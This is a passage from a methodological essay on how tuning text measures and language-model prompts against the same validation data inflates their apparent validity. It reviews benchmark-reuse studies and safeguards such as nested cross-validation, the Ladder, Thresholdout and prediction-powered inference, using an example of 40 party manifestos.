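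| Versions tried | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

If all the errors were identical, the factor would stay at 16 no matter how many versions she tried. A correlation of 0.9 keeps the inflation of the best score modest, but 20 tries still reduce the factor by more than half.

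An invalid measure can also pass a check without any tuning if the check is easy. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes three studies with questionnaires written to be uninterpretable. One study took a well-known scale about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". The answers of 400 participants still had a robust factor structure (the items grouped together as a good scale's should) and high internal consistency (answers to the items agreed with one another). Passing those checks is therefore weak evidence of validity, because a meaningless scale can also pass them. Repeated tuning likewise makes passing a difficult check weak evidence.

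### Hacking validity

Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, coined the term "validity hacking", or v-hacking, for exploiting the freedom researchers have in testing a measure and reporting the results. They modelled the term on p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. They examined 26 scales using data from 144,496 experimental sessions. When judged by internal consistency alone, as is usual, 88% of the scales looked valid. Hussey and Hughes then also tested whether people's scores were stable over time, whether the items grouped as intended, and whether the scale worked the same way across age and gender groups. Only one scale (4%) did well on all the tests.

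The scales failed most often on the tests that researchers report least. This pattern would appear if researchers hid failed tests, but also if they habitually ran only the one test that journals expect. The data don't show which explanation is right, and only hiding failures would be hacking.

Replication Index's *hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), written before Hussey and Hughes's article was formally published, rejects their charge as false and complains that they ignored convergent and discriminant validity. The objection is partly right for questionnaires, since a scale with an untidy structure can still agree well with other measures of the same trait. It does little to help the researcher with the manifestos, because she tuned her measure to agree with another measure. Hussey and Hughes wrote about a scale's internal structure, but their concern extends naturally to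 external checks like hers.

Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, use a wider term, questionable measurement practices, for decisions that "raise doubts about the validity of the measures". The term covers both deliberate misrepresentation and simple failure to report how a score was produced. They illustrate how much freedom researchers have with a ten-item questionnaire, which can give 1,023 different total scores depending on which items are added up. By the same count, a 20-word list for scoring hostility has more than a million versions. Researchers have used this freedom in published work, scoring one laboratory task, the competitive reaction time task, in more than 150 ways across 130 publications.

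Flake and Fried accept that some changes to a scale are necessary, but they ask researchers to report and justify any change and to say whether they made it before or after collecting data. On the strictest reading of Cureton, disclosure would not make the correlation count as evidence, because the result is still tuned. The odds calculation supports the milder conclusion that disclosure helps, because a reader who knows that the researcher tried five versions can use a factor between 4 and 10 instead of guessing.

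### One look, and good intentions

Contrary to the strict view, data used once for tuning lose some of their value as evidence but keep much of it. If the researcher gets one second chance, with independent errors, an invalid measure's chance of passing rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the factor by which a pass raises the odds that the measure is valid falls from 16 to about 10.

Knowing the full record can weaken the evidence more than knowing only that she had a second chance. Suppose she discloses that the first version failed and the second passed. A valid measure fails 20% of the time and an invalid one 95%, so the failure multiplies the odds that the measure is valid by 0.21, and the two results together multiply them by about 3.4. After two failures and a pass, the factor is about 0.7, so the sceptic should trust the measure slightly less than before she began. This again assumes that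 the versions are all valid or all invalid. If her revision repaired a real fault, the early failures are weak evidence about the final version, and the case for it depends largely on whether the repair makes sense.

Statisticians disagree about how to treat a first version that passes when she would have kept revising had it failed. Those who reason with Bayes's rule would keep the factor of 16, because the later tries never took place. Others discount the pass, because the whole procedure would have given an invalid measure many more chances. The second group has the better case whenever a reader can't verify that the version that passed was the first.

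The strict rule is easier to verify in practice because it doesn't require researchers to remember every choice they made after seeing the data. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, researchers often alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives examples of circular reasoning that is easy to miss even for someone looking for it. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* extends the criticism to researchers' selection of stimuli, task settings and variables, so the choices they would have to track go well beyond voxels or prompts. The strict rule overstates the damage done by a single look at the data, but it also protects against repeated looks that nobody recorded.

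An invalid measure has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent checks, whether the researcher is trying to deceive her readers or to correct the model's misreading of a farmers' party. Flake and Fried make the same point about measurement generally, that researchers have this flexibility whether or not they mean to exploit it. Her motives do affect what she reports, and therefore how well readers can judge the result.

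Her reasons for a change can also matter, if they determine whether she keeps it. Suppose she adds the rule about border security because her definition of hostility requires it, and would keep it even if the correlation fell. Then the score did not affect her decision, although it may have prompted her to reread the manifesto. If she would have dropped the rule had the correlation fallen, her decision depended on the survey, however good her reason for proposing the rule.

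## The view that reusing validation data does little harm in practice

Machine-learning researchers have openly broken the strict rule against reusing validation data for years. They compare models on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed test questions, and use earlier results on those questions to guide the next model. In the theoretical worst case for this adaptive reuse, published scores would by now be a poor guide to performance on new data. Several groups have tested old models on new questions and found far less damage than the theory allows.

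### New test sets for old benchmarks

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a program chooses one of 1,000 labels for a photograph. Feldman and colleagues note that by 2019 researchers had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

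Accuracy on the new images fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old images, or the new images might have been harder. To distinguish these explanations, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models came from teams who had seen more results on the old test set, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall more, but it fell less. On ImageNet, the early network AlexNet fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the leading model fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and the old leader came third on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. They could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest images they had gathered.

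This comparison can detect optimism in the scores only if it grows from older to newer models. If tuning had inflated every score by the same two points, the resulting loss would look the same as the effect of harder images. The study is therefore better evidence about which model is best than about how well any one model performs.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of harder images because it usually divides each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was no more than two points, and public scores were about as likely to be too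 low as too high. Among the top tenth of entries in the four most popular of these 34 competitions, one of which drew 35,000 submissions, public scores were about one point too high in one competition and about one point too low in another.

Roelofs and colleagues did find more gaps between public and private scores than chance alone would produce, especially among the top entries, so some overfitting probably occurred. With test sets of 100,000 cases or more, however, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The five competitions with larger average gaps all had either small test sets or a public-private split that was not properly random. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, is more cautious and relies on the private scores because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

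The study closest to text measurement concerns the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), where the answer to each question is a few words from an accompanying Wikipedia passage. Models are scored from 0 to 100 on how well their words overlap with the correct ones, a measure called F1. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 7,938 new questions about 48 other Wikipedia articles from the original pool. They then ran more than 100 models that teams had submitted over several years on these questions. The models' old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average.

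The best models lost somewhat more than the weaker ones, which could be a sign of overfitting. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a model with an old score of 77.2 lost only 0.7 points. But Miller and colleagues also answered a sample of the questions themselves, and their score fell from 95.1 to 92.4. Their answers had not been tuned to the old test set, so the extra loss among the best models probably comes from the new questions rather than overfitting.

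Teams also relied heavily on SQuAD's published development set of 10,570 questions and answers to choose between versions of their models. Scores on it still matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three models, whose developers had trained them on the development questions. Changing the kind of text did much more harm than years of reuse. When Miller and colleagues had workers write questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, the models' average scores fell by 14.0 points on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while human readers' scores fell by about 3.

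### Why the harm has stayed small

The size of the validation set explains much of why reusing it does little harm. On 50,000 images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right three-quarters of the time has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. If researchers tried 1,000 unrelated models of equal quality, the best score would overstate that model's true accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

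Real models also tend to make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the 0.6 points to about 0.4. The paper also calculated how many models, chosen in advance, researchers could test on ImageNet and still have a 95% chance that every score is within one point of its true value. The usual formula gives about 257,000, and allowing for similarity quadruples that number.

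Having many labels also protects against overfitting, since a low-scoring submission reveals little about which of 1,000 labels was right. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. Their best attack started from a good existing model and considered only the labels that this model rated most likely for each image. It gained about three points after 5,000 submissions. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would do this by accident.

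### Recent tests with language models

Newer studies find much the same pattern when language models do the research. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents improve models on eight datasets, including one for judging the sentiment of sentences. An agent could revise its code several hundred times and saw the validation score after each attempt. On all eight datasets, scores on held-out data the agent never saw kept pace with its validation scores.

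Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because good strategies are short. They gave a second agent the training data and a summary of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. It matched the first agent at 38 of 41 stages. A summary that short can carry very little information about particular validation cases. The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 stages, and a fresh agent working from a short summary could not reproduce those gains.

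In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They took eight models for each of five tasks, three of them about text. For each of 30 random divisions of the data, they trained 30 versions of each model with randomly chosen settings, 36,000 in all. From each set of 30, they picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score, and compared the two on the test data. The table gives the average difference across the eight models.

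| Task | Examples available | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,767 | 1.8 |
| MNIST-1D: which digit does a signal represent? | 4,000 | 1.1 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 4,076 | 1.3 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 9,594 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10: what does a photograph show? | 60,000 | 0.1 |

The inflation is modest in every dataset, but it is about 15 times as large in the smallest as in the largest. For one model on RTE, it reached 2.8 points. Fregonara and colleagues note that the inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the inflation always raises the score, so it does not average out over many runs as ordinary variation does.

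When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the models on the test data, the leader stayed the same on every task, and only two neighbouring pairs changed places. When they tuned one model on the test data and its rivals on validation data, that model rose in the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Equal tuning is therefore much less harmful than unequal tuning. They chose the settings for each version at random, so no version was based on the results of an earlier one. They note that manual tuning, which does use earlier results, could produce larger gaps.

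Blum and Hardt offered another reason why benchmarks have held up well: researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best result so far, so they learn little about the test data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best in some respect. They tried to overfit four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and merging the results by majority vote. When the benchmarks revealed only new records for the overall score, the merged system ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When they revealed the task scores of each submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95%. Allouah and Duchi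 leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. A text measure that has to pass convergent, discriminant and criterion checks also has several criteria, so its developer gets this richer feedback.

### Inflated scores in practice

Some benchmark scores have turned out to be too high, though test-set tuning is not always the reason. GSM8k is a set of grade-school mathematics problems that AI companies have often used to show progress in reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems were no harder, since people solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. Some models nevertheless scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, though the strongest models of the time lost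 little or nothing.

Models that were more likely to generate the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that some of those problems had leaked into their training data. Leakage is a different problem from tuning, but it resembles the risk Corti and Siraj acknowledged, that their models had already learned about the parties from other texts. Such knowledge can raise a correlation even if a researcher runs the check only once. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that most models did worse when the questions in six benchmarks were reworded, though their ranking stayed largely the same.

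Selection can inflate scores even when no test questions are reused, as Chatbot Arena shows. Visitors to this website type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good and their errors independent, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. Fresh questions from the public don't prevent this inflation, because it comes from publishing only the best score. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

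The researcher's 0.81 is more like a published Arena score than an ImageNet result, because her readers see only the best score.

### From thousands of test questions to forty manifestos

Some of this evidence helps her. Choosing between prompts is easier than measuring how good they are, because she scores them all on the same parties and similar prompts share most of their errors. Suppose one prompt has a true correlation of 0.65 and another 0.60. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the better prompt scores higher on 40 manifestos about 87% of the time. If their errors are independent, it scores higher only about 64% of the time.

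A claim of validity depends on how large the correlation is. The benchmark rankings held up partly because tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts, but that kind of increase in her correlation would mislead her readers. They may also compare her 0.81 with correlations that other researchers obtained without tuning, and this kind of unequal comparison changed many ranks in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment.

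She also has far too few cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. To estimate a correlation of 0.60 to within 0.01, she would need about 16,000 parties, and the Chapel Hill survey covers 279. Bertran and colleagues give a guarantee for an agent that learns only whether each attempt beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and no more than seven improvements, the final measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence. With 40 cases, the same formula gives a margin of 53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

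The Kaggle contest most like her study is one of the exceptions. Entrants had to judge the sentiment of reviews, and they made 3,528 submissions on a test set of 400 public reviews and 100 private ones, according to the appendix by Roelofs and colleagues. With only 100 private reviews, a gap between the public and private scores could come from overfitting or from an unlucky split. Other small test sets have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, entrants in the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. On *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for ranking search results, the leader on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private ones.

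Benchmark models are also fitted mostly to separate training data. ImageNet supplies more than a million training images, and researchers use the test set only to choose among the trained models. The researcher in this case has no separate training data. SQuAD's development answers were as public as the expert survey, but she could write a rule for each of 40 manifestos, and nobody could do that for 10,570 questions.

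Correlating scores with expert placements is also closer to predicting a number (regression) than to choosing a label. Both Roelofs et al. and Fregonara et al. left open whether overfitting is worse for regression.

The benchmark evidence applies much better to a study with thousands of hand-coded texts. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 85% and make independent errors, the best would score about 90% on 200 speeches but about 86% on 5,000. This requires the texts to be reasonably independent. One of the Kaggle exceptions had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Five thousand sentences from 40 manifestos also provide less evidence than 5,000 independent sentences, and the more alike the sentences within each manifesto are, the closer the effective sample size comes to 40.

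## The view that reuse can be controlled or corrected

Benchmarks resist overfitting largely because they are big. Researchers with less data have looked for procedures that let them tune a model and still report a result that readers can trust. Most of these procedures keep some data out of the tuning or limit what the researcher learns each time the data are used. Others leave the model's errors in place and correct the estimates that those errors affect. All of these procedures use up data, and some need too much to work with only 40 manifestos.

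### Repeating the tuning inside each fold

The simplest safeguard is to split the data into training, development and held-out sets. The score on the held-out set is right on average if its cases come from the population of interest and the developer uses them only once. The drawback is that a good share of the data is never used to build the model.

Cross-validation leaves more data for building each model. It extends Mosier's method of exchanging two halves of the data to, say, ten parts called folds, each of which serves once as the test for a model built on the other nine. If the developer has already used all the data to choose the model's settings, the folds no longer provide an independent test, because every fold has influenced that choice.

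*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared two ways of tuning a classifier with only two adjustable settings on 13 small benchmark datasets. Choosing the settings once on all the data before cross-validating gave a lower error rate on every dataset than choosing them afresh within each fold. The median gap was only 0.2 percentage points, but it was 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset (26.3% against 27.5%). Gaps of this size are often as large as the differences between competing algorithms. In a related experiment, fixing the settings after the first few splits improved the measured results most when the method of choosing settings was least reliable, so the bias can also change which algorithm seems best.

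In nested cross-validation, an inner loop chooses the settings afresh for each fold, and an outer loop tests the result on cases the inner loop did not use. The average score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, rather than one finished model, since each fold may end up with different settings.

Like Mosier's design, nested cross-validation suits tuning that can be repeated from scratch, such as automatic prompt tuning or a choice from a list of versions that the researcher wrote before she looked at the survey. If she had listed all 144 versions of her study in advance, she would need only 5,760 scores, one for each manifesto under each version. She would divide the 40 parties into five folds of eight. For each fold, she would find the version with the highest correlation on the other 32 parties and record its correlation on the eight. If every version had a true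 correlation of 0.60 and independent errors, the best version would show about 0.81 on all 40 parties, but the average across the folds would be close to 0.60. That average would be less precise than the correlation for a single version fixed in advance, with a standard error of about 0.20 on Fisher's z scale instead of 0.164.

### Splitting the texts before reading them

Many researchers develop their measures by reading, so they cannot repeat the tuning mechanically. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) propose a workflow for these researchers in *How to make causal inferences using texts*. They focus mainly on experiments in which researchers discover categories in people's written answers, then use the same answers to test whether the experiment changed what people wrote. The rule for sorting texts into categories, which they call the codebook function, may be a coding manual, a word list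 or a topic model. If researchers develop this rule from the answers they use for the test, a different random assignment of people to groups could have produced different categories, and the researchers may mistake noise for an effect.

In this workflow, the researchers split the texts at random, by default into equal halves, before doing anything else with them, including preprocessing. A survey firm can hold the test half to make the separation credible. The researchers may revise the codebook as often as they like on the training half, where they validate it by close reading. They then fix the codebook, the category labels and some example documents, and apply them once to the test half to estimate the effect. In a last round of validation, they check whether the labels still fit the test texts, but they can no longer change anything.

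Egami, Fong and colleagues tried this on a survey experiment about immigration. Respondents read about a 28-year-old man convicted of entering the United States illegally. One group was told that he had been to prison before, once for a violent crime, and the other was told that he had never been in prison. Respondents then said in their own words what should happen to him, and a topic model sorted the answers.

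In a run with 1,299 respondents, the researchers labelled the topics as prison, deportation or permission to stay. In the test half, they found that some labels were inaccurate and that people also gave other kinds of answer. Relabelling the topics would have turned the test half into development data, so the team ran the experiment again with 1,094 new respondents. This time, two members labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before they opened the test half. Respondents who read about the man's criminal record wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment, while the others wrote more about letting him stay or about the circumstances.

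The test half had revealed a fault in a measure that had looked fine in training, and following the rule then required the team to run a new experiment. With a much larger collection of consumer complaints, they could put just 10% of the texts in the training set. They also acknowledge that some measures leave no data to hold out. Political scientists developed the Polity scores of democracy using the full population of countries, so no test set exists.

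### The Ladder

Researchers who need to consult held-out data many times can ask someone else to keep the data and restrict the answers they get from it. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to do this for competition leaderboards, where entrants try to raise their best score.

The organiser chooses a step, for example one percentage point. When an entrant submits a model, the Ladder compares its score with the entrant's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the entrant sees it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again. If the best so far is 72%, a submission that scores 72.5% returns 72%, and one that scores 73.4% returns 73%. The entrant therefore never sees the small random differences that the coin-toss voting trick relies on.

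The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. With a one-point step, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, which limits the number of sequences. Each sequence could lead the entrant to a different next model, but the total number of models is small enough for the ordinary bound on models fixed in advance to cover all of them. In the worst case, the error on n cases after k submissions grows in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), much more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error possible with full scores.

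Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a version of the voting trick on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading, while the Ladder's score was no more inflated than the best of the same number of random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to the photograph competition, and the rankings barely changed. The replay used a version of the Ladder with no step size to choose, which shows a new score only if it beats the old one by more than the standard error of the difference.

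The Ladder assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a single entrant holds. The Ladder also does not remove the inflation that comes from picking the best of k models. Blum and Hardt prove that, with n cases, no scoring rule can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even when the entrant fixes all the models in advance.

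### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues built a more general gatekeeper called Thresholdout. The analyst can see the training set but not the held-out set, and can ask about any average of values between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout starts with a threshold, for example 0.04, and a budget, which is the number of times it may reveal a held-out result. For each question, it takes these steps:

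1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between them with the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
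5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single held-out case from having much effect on an answer. This property, called differential privacy, comes from research on publishing statistics about people without exposing individuals. Here it prevents the analyst from learning the quirks of the particular held-out cases.

Most questions don't use up the held-out data, because most models built in good faith do about as well on it as on the training data. The number of questions an analyst can ask can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number about overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes an alternative that scientists would use to confirm hypotheses before publication.

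Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on the 10,000 coin-toss labels that had produced a held-out accuracy of over 63%. When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-out set, the same strategy no longer overfitted to it, and the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. These tests used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice but do not test the guarantee itself.

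### Publishing the frozen model

The gatekeeper methods limit what a researcher learns during tuning. In *External validation of machine learning models*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) instead allow any amount of tuning but have researchers publicly declare when it ends. They report that in biomedical research, their field, only about 10% of studies that build predictive models test them on external data.

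They argue that ordinary preregistration fits such studies badly, since nobody can list thousands of model parameters before seeing any data. In their design, researchers finish the model, deposit everything needed to run it in a public archive, including the preprocessing steps and the model's weights, and only then collect the data for the external test. They call the result a registered model. The dated deposit shows that the model did not change after the test data arrived, which readers of an ordinary paper have to take on trust.

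Gallitto and colleagues suggest that researchers decide when to stop building the model and start testing it during data collection, for example by checking after every ten new participants. Once the study has reached a minimum size, building stops when more data would hardly improve the model, when the remaining participants would be just enough to give the desired chance of a significant external result (80% in their tests), or when the number left has fallen to a preset minimum. In simulations with four medical datasets, this rule kept up to 79% of the cases for the external test when the total was small and as little as 8% when it was large. The common 80/20 split often left too few cases for a conclusive test.

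The design assumes that data collection is still under way. In the published reviews of *External validation of machine learning models*, Qingyu Zhao asked how it could apply to data that researchers had already finished collecting, and whether there was a minimum sample size. Both questions matter for the researcher with the manifestos. Unlike brain researchers with their own models, she also cannot deposit the model's weights if she uses a commercial language model. She can deposit her prompt, her code and the model's version number, but the company may withdraw that version. Using an open model that she can archive avoids this problem.

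### What survives with 40 parties

The Ladder and Thresholdout cannot help her. Both work with averages, so she would first have to turn the survey into labels, such as hostile or not hostile. For 20 tries on 40 parties, the Ladder's guarantee at 95% confidence allows an error of more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 labelled speeches, it would still allow an error of about 0.14, though the method does much better than its guarantee in experiments.

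Thresholdout's guarantee is even more demanding. To answer 20 questions to within 0.1, with a budget of one and 95% confidence, it needs about 1.1 million held-out cases. Looser settings do not help much. If she puts 20 parties in each set and her prompt labels three-quarters of parties correctly in general, the two sets will give different accuracies about 85% of the time by chance alone. The smallest possible difference is 0.05, so at a threshold of 0.04 nearly every question would use up budget. At a threshold of 0.3, Thresholdout would usually return the training score that she had tuned. Both methods also need hidden labels, but anyone can download the expert survey.

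Splitting the data still works, but the estimate is imprecise. If she develops the prompt on 20 parties and finds a correlation of 0.60 on the other 20, the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.82. With only 10 held-out parties, it runs from −0.05 to 0.89. A test this small would probably expose the list of 100 meaningless words, because its correlation would drop from about 0.79 to around zero, but it could not distinguish a true correlation of 0.60 from one of 0.75.

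A simpler method that Dwork and colleagues call SparseValidate suits her better, because it gives only yes-or-no answers and limits the number of yeses. A colleague keeps the placements of 20 parties and tells her only whether each new prompt passes. With a single try, a correlation of about 0.38 would be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If she wants up to five tries, the colleague can require about 0.52, which corresponds to the 1% level, and the chance that any of five worthless prompts passes stays below 5%. This holds even if she revises the prompt after each failure, because until the first pass she learns only how many prompts have failed. The stricter threshold lowers the chance that a prompt with a true correlation of 0.60 passes a given try from about 89% to about 69%. A pass would still show only that the correlation is above zero. She would also have to avoid looking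 up the 20 placements herself.

Gallitto and colleagues simulated samples as small as 49 cases, close to her 40. At that size, their rule used about 10 cases to build the model and 39 to test it. On average, the external test was significant for diagnosing breast cancer, where the model was right about 90% of the time, but not for estimating age from brain scans. Ten cases are very few for training a classifier, but they may be enough to show that a language model's prompt is ambiguous.

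Her best source of new data is probably the rest of the survey, which covers 279 parties. Unless her 40 are all the parties she wants to study, she could publish the finished prompt and run it once on manifestos from other countries. A lower correlation there would be hard to interpret, because the prompt could be overfitted or parties there could express hostility differently. Egami, Fong and colleagues point out that a codebook for right-wing populism in the United States would include support for protectionism and Donald Trump, while a British one should focus more on distaste for the European Union. If her 40 parties are the whole population of interest, she is in the same position as the developers of the Polity scores, unless she waits for new elections and a new wave of the survey.

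### Correcting an estimate with a random sample of labels

All these safeguards protect a claim about how good the model is. Often the researcher wants to use the model's labels to estimate something else, such as the share of 10,000 parliamentary speeches that are hostile to immigration, or whether opposition members make more hostile speeches. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows why accurate labels are not enough for this. In a simulation where the labels were 90% accurate, a regression that treated them as correct gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The errors did not cancel out because the model made them more often for some kinds of document than for others.

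Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, needs expert codes for a random sample of the documents:

1. The researcher draws 500 of the 10,000 speeches at random, and experts code them. Each speech has a 5% chance of selection. She may sample some kinds of speech more heavily, as long as she knows every speech's chance and none is zero.
2. The language model labels all 10,000 speeches.
3. She divides the speeches into five groups. For each group, she trains a small prediction model on the coded speeches in the other four, so that it predicts the expert's code from the language model's label and other facts about the speech. This is called cross-fitting.
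4. Each speech receives its predicted value. If experts coded it, she also adds the difference between their code and the prediction, divided by 0.05.
5. She uses these corrected values as the outcome in her regression.

Dividing by 0.05 makes each coded speech stand for 20 speeches. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for each of 20 similar speeches, but none is hostile. On average, experts will have coded one of them. That speech receives 0.8 − 0.8/0.05 = −15.2, an absurd value for a single speech, while the other 19 keep their 0.8. The total is 19 × 0.8 − 15.2 = 0, the correct number of hostile speeches.

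Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a closely related method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. In its simplest form, it averages the model's labels over all the documents and adds the average difference between human and model labels in the sample. Suppose the language model calls 30% of the 10,000 speeches hostile. In the random sample of 500, it calls 28% hostile and the experts call 22% hostile. The corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%. This is higher than the 22% from the hand-coded sample alone because the sample contains slightly too few of the speeches the model flags. If 3% of the sampled speeches are hostile ones the model missed and 9% are ones it wrongly flagged, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points either way, compared with 3.6 for the hand-coded sample alone.

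The gain in precision is modest here and would be larger with a better model, but the protection against bias does not depend on the model's quality. Egami, Hinck and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their estimates are centred on the right value and their intervals are valid, however biased the language model's labels are. The intervals also behaved roughly as they should on 18 real datasets. A prompt that picks up general nationalism would still lead to a sound estimate of how many speeches the experts would call hostile, but with a wider interval.

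The method applies only when the text measure is the outcome in a regression and all the documents are available from the start. It corrects the estimate for the whole collection but not the scores of individual documents, so it cannot make any one party's hostility score more reliable. It also does not help her with the 40 manifestos, because the experts have already placed every party and there are no others to extrapolate to.

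### Which labels can also guide the prompt

If the researcher uses the 500 coded speeches both to improve the prompt and to correct the estimate, the correction will be too small, because the tuned prompt makes fewer errors on those speeches than on the other 9,500. Suppose she tries 20 equally good prompts with independent errors and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 codes. Its error rate in the sample will be about 9% instead of the true 12%, and the estimated share of hostile speeches will be about 1.4 points too high. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the bias falls to about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the margin of error of 3.1 points. Revising prompts by reading the individual mistakes could produce a larger bias.

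Tuning on separate labels is the safe choice for a person who writes her own prompts, because it avoids the problem. If she uses 100 of the 500 codes to develop the prompt and the other 400 to correct the estimate, the margin of error grows only from 3.1 to about 3.5 points.

If a program does the tuning, she can extend cross-fitting to the prompt and use every label for both purposes. The program uses the codes in four of the five groups to write a prompt, and the language model uses that prompt to label the speeches in the fifth. After five rounds, every coded speech has a label from a prompt written without using its code. The tuning has to start from scratch in each round, as in nested cross-validation. Egami, Hinck and colleagues use cross-fitting only for the small prediction model in step 3. They assume that the language model's labels do not depend on the expert codes, and they leave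 the effects of prompt tuning to future work.

Both methods treat the expert codes as the truth. If the coders count every call for lower immigration as hostile, the corrected figure accurately estimates how many speeches contain such calls or other hostility, even if the researcher means something else by "hostile". After correction, the validity of the estimate therefore depends on the codes rather than the model. The validity of the codes depends in turn on the definition in the codebook, which researchers usually keep revising as they read the texts.

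## The view that tuning belongs to building a measure

In *Text as Data*, a textbook for social scientists, Grimmer, Roberts and Stewart (2022) treat revising a codebook while reading the texts as ordinary good research, though it can look like the overfitting that Cureton warned against. They recommend a "sequential, iterative, and inductive" approach, in which researchers start with a rough concept, sharpen it as they see what the texts contain, and test what they think they have learned on new material.

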